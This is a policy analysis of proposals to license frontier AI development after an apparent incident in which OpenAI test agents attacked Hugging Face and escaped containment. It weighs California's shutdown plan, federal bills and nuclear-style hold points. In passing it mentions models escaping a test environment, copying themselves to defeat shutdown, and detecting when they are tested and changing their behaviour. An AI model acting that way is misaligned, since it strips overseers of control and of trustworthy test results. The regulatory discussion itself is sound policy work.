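Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. At least eight states had already sued the company over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. Florida filed the first of these suits on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks from users. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according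 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Florida's theory is more conventional because it concerns what a seller told users about a product. California is trying to apply similar law to a developer's statements about experiments on models that nobody could yet buy. If California succeeds, other developers will face the same legal risk for their statements about internal testing.

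The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face attack, though Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such investigations can take years, and opening one does not mean the FTC has found that any company broke the law.

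The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually negotiates an order governing the company's future conduct, and it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises. The order required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. If an AI developer had given only a vague assurance about monitoring, a similar order could require it to monitor by set dates and have an outsider check the work, but the FTC would first have to find that the developer had made a false statement.

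California's case has barely begun. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss either claim before anyone examines the test records.

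## Should frontier AI development need a licence? The proposals and the objections

Two days after California sued OpenAI, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a plan for the state to write AI safety standards itself. It came from California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) quotes one of the experts, Rob Reich of Stanford University, complaining that a developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models.

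The plan would not create a licensing scheme, because a developer could still start training a model without permission. But it would give the state several powers that nuclear regulators exercise through licences, and some proposals in Congress go further.

### What California's plan would change

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework. The state would set minimum standards under the plan, and independent organisations would test models against them during training and after release. These organisations would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

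Developers would have to prove that they met the standards. If a developer could not, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. This resembles a licence condition, except that the developer could continue until the state won in court, whereas a licence would make it wait from the start.

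Each developer would also have to prepare and test a plan for switching off its models, which would include looking for ways the shutdown might fail, such as a model copying itself elsewhere. If a company refused to act, the state could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

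Another power concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The effect of such a cap depends on what counts as research. If Larkfield, the invented developer, spends 30% of its computing power on automated research and relabels a third of that as product engineering, it will report 20% while doing the same work. A cap on the share would also let a company double its automated research whenever it doubled its computing power.

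The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face escape under this rule.

Some of these recommendations would fit into a licence better than others.

| Recommendation | Would it work as a licence condition? |
|---|---|
| State safety standards | Yes. The developer could not weaken them by itself. |
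| Independent testing throughout training | Yes. It would create hold points if the next stage had to wait for the results. |
| Tested shutdown plan | Yes. The regulator could check it before training began. |
| Cap on automated AI research | Yes, as an operating limit, if the law defined "research" tightly. |
| Emergency shutdown order | Partly. The state would also need this power over anyone operating without a licence. |
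| 48-hour incident reports | Partly. Smaller developers without licences can have incidents too. |
| Protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees | No. These people need rights of their own under general law. |
| Surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing | No. This is a way of raising money. |

In Britain, an operator ordered to shut down a reactor needs the regulator's consent to restart it, whereas California's plan would put the burden on the state to lift its order.

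### Licensing the auditors first

California has already begun to regulate the people who check AI developers, through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes how the laws work together.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of AI developers' compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could see what an auditor had read.

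SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or verifier, although an audit may reduce the developer's legal liability if its system causes harm. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

The auditors still depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November plan would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. That would probably protect independence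 better than the register, because an auditor would not lose the next contract for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

### Earlier proposals for a licence

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2026 he issued an order asking officials to reconsider some of the same measures (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

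Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in 2025. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The daily rate settles how to count a long violation, which SB 53 leaves open. If Larkfield deployed a model for 30 days without complying, it would owe at least $30 million.

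Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a requirement for federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, whereas *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit to work on such systems at all. A permit required only for deployment would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

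The sponsors present the bill as a way to enforce promises that AI companies have already made. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has done enough to back them up. The office made this argument in September, before Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run.

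Other proposals would regulate the organisations that assess AI developers, and developers could begin work without permission. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create a federal office to license independent assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives the government a larger role, in which officials would examine developers directly, update binding standards on a fixed cycle, and eventually assign one verifier to each area of risk.

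Supporters of requiring permission in advance argue that fines and lawsuits come too late. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that insurance and compensation funds assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is catastrophic. The formula in the opening section has the same limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Beyond a certain size of disaster, a larger penalty adds no deterrence.

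### How a licence for a training run could work

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a developer should have to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This hold point could form part of a licence. Nobody has operated such a system for AI, so the design below borrows from the nuclear cases.

Larkfield wants to spend 96 days training its largest model yet. In its application, it describes the size of the run, where it will keep the model weights, and who is responsible for safety. It cannot prove that the finished model will be safe, because the model does not exist yet. In its first safety case, it therefore argues only that it can predict roughly what the model will be able to do, contain it, and stop the run if the prediction is wrong.

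The regulator's licence conditions require Larkfield to keep the weights secure, monitor its agents continuously, and test for agreed dangers using agreed methods. Larkfield must request an amendment to change a condition, but it can make minor changes without one if they pass a screening like the one American reactor operators use.

Hold points during training could be expensive if the computers stood idle at each one. If testing and review took 21 days and idle computers cost $2 million a day, stopping after an eighth, a quarter and a half of the run would add 63 days and cost $126 million. The regulator could instead let training continue during the review, as long as the run did not pass the next doubling. Larkfield would save a copy of the model on day 12, after an eighth of the training, and could not go past a quarter until the regulator had accepted the results for that copy.

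| Copy tested after | Run may continue to | Training days before the limit | Wait if review takes 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the run | One quarter | 12 | 9 days |
| One quarter | One half | 24 | None |
| One half | The end | 48 | None |

The delay falls to nine days and the cost to $18 million. But the model may have had twice as much training as the last copy anyone tested, so Larkfield's tests need a margin large enough to cover the difference. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it could not yet predict such a margin with confidence.

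Limits based on computing power will also miss some dangers, because a model can gain abilities from new tools or from later training that uses relatively little computing. Larkfield should therefore need separate permission before it lets agents practise hacking, uses the model widely inside the company, or gives customers access. The first requirement would have made OpenAI show that its test environment could contain the agents before it removed their safeguards.

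The regulator keeps the register of open items, and only the regulator can close an entry. Each entry names the hold point it blocks. An unexplained test result might block further training, while a gap in documentation might block only release. This would let minor work stay open, as it did at Hunterston, without letting a serious hazard slip through at a handover meeting.

After release, the permission lapses unless the regulator accepts a new evaluation every six months, or sooner if the model changes substantially. Larkfield's missed tests on 30 June would then cause the permission to lapse automatically.

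### Can anyone judge the evidence?

A licence depends on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and those tests are still poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that the tests are becoming less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

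Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Longer testing would not solve this. It is also unclear what should happen after a bad result. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

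Supporters can reply that the developer should bear the uncertainty, since it wants to build the model. But if nobody can write a convincing safety case, putting the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban. People who want a ban should argue for it openly.

A better reply is that many useful conditions don't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether staff read monitoring alerts, and whether the shutdown procedure works. OpenAI's failures in July were largely in areas like these. Where prediction is unavoidable, the regulator can grant permission for short periods, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation did after EDF's forecast of cracking proved too low. So the objection, though strong against a licence that certifies models as safe, is much weaker against one that controls how companies train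 and test them.

### Slow reviews and the nuclear example

British nuclear reviews can take three months, and an AI review of that length would last about as long as Larkfield's whole training run. An AI developer might release several versions of a model in the time it takes to license a reactor. Detailed licence conditions could also be out of date before the next renewal.

Opponents of licensing can cite American nuclear power as a warning. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules, complaining that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on whether existing reactors could keep operating, and called for enforcing them by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants.

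Supporters of licensing can cite the same industry's hold points and resident inspectors, as well as criticism of the order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists warned put speed ahead of safety and threatened the NRC's independence. It is too early to tell from accident records whether the reviews have become weaker, because a flaw that a hurried reviewer misses may stay hidden for decades, as the Nimrod's hot-air duct did.

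The NRC's record also does not show that a licence has to be slow. At Vogtle, NRC staff avoided a long wait at the end by reviewing evidence as it arrived. The overlapping reviews in Larkfield's licence are based on the same idea.

A deadline for the regulator may still be sensible, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. If the application is approved automatically, a training run can start before the review is finished whenever the agency is short of staff. If the run stays on hold, the developer bears the delay. A cap on fees puts pressure on the agency without approving anything, but it could leave less money for reviewers who are already behind. For a training run, staying on hold is the safest rule, provided that the legislature funds enough staff.

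### Who would do the checking?

Governments would have to find those staff in a field where companies employ most of the experts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. The federal government's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Wiblin, who supports the Californian plan, accepts that there are also not yet enough outside evaluators to audit every company in depth.

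The regulator would at least have few licences to oversee. SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025, far fewer than the number of reactors the NRC oversees. Licence fees could pay for specialists, and a licence condition could require developers to supply computing power for the regulator's tests.

Licensed verifiers would help with staff numbers, but the regulator would still need enough knowledge to recognise bad work. QinetiQ and the regulator at Hamaoka were well qualified, but each relied on what a company chose to show it. A small agency that chose its own tests and saw the raw results might catch more problems than a large one that read summaries.

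This objection is a good reason to build the agency before it has to make difficult decisions, but a weaker reason never to build it, because experts will stay at the companies if no public body offers them this work.

### Large companies and small ones

A licence has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company. If preparing a safety case and paying for reviews cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The largest developers might therefore welcome a licence as protection from new rivals.

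Their public statements encourage this suspicion. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic again called for tighter rules, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Trump had asked in September why an industry's leaders would seek regulation that could bankrupt them. They may expect it to hurt their competitors more, or they may be frightened by what their own models did in July. Both motives may be present, and the statements alone don't show which matters more.

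A threshold would deal with much of the problem. If a licence used SB 53's tests of revenue and computing power, a start-up building a modest model would not need one. The November plan might not include such a threshold. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas Wiblin and UA.News describe duties for large developers. The bill's drafters will have to settle which companies it covers.

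Exempting small companies is risky because, as training methods improve, a company below the threshold may be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest. A revenue test is especially unsuitable, because a new company can have billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. A threshold based on the size of the training run and the model's tested abilities would match the danger better, and the government could subsidise reviews for small companies that crossed it.

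### Moving abroad

Unlike a nuclear reactor, AI development can move abroad, because developers can rent computers in other countries. A licence in one country also does not restrain developers based in another. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason to speed up AI development. If strict rules slowed only the more careful companies, the result could be worse than having no licence. Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on competitors for the same reason.

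Wiblin thinks companies could not quickly escape Californian rules, because they cannot move all their researchers out of the state in a few months. The rules could also cover companies based elsewhere that do business in California. Both points are reasonable in the short term, but over several years a company could open its next laboratory in another state, and a court might decide that California had regulated too far beyond its borders.

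A national licence would be harder to avoid, since few developers would give up American customers. The government could keep a foreign model out of the American market if it had not passed the same evaluations, but could not stop the developer from training it. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

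This objection is the hardest of the five to answer with a better-designed licence. Its strength depends on how close foreign rivals are and whether other governments adopt similar rules. It is also weaker against conditions that place little burden on developers. Keeping hacking agents inside a secure test environment is unlikely to decide a race with China, whereas a long pause in training might.

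### What the law requires now

No US federal law requires a frontier AI developer to obtain a licence, or to finish a safety evaluation before it trains or releases a model. According to Tam's *United States*, a summary from late November 2026, the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, including the White House accord. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Bills that would require audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment have not become law.

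Some of these bills could also remove state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told a reporter the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether that is a good trade depends on how readily federal officials would block models.

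California may move first. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He has endorsed standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown powers, but Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on automated research. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

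Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, though Trump can still veto their bills. The law firm WilmerHale expects more hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), it advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they make match what they tell Congress and regulators.
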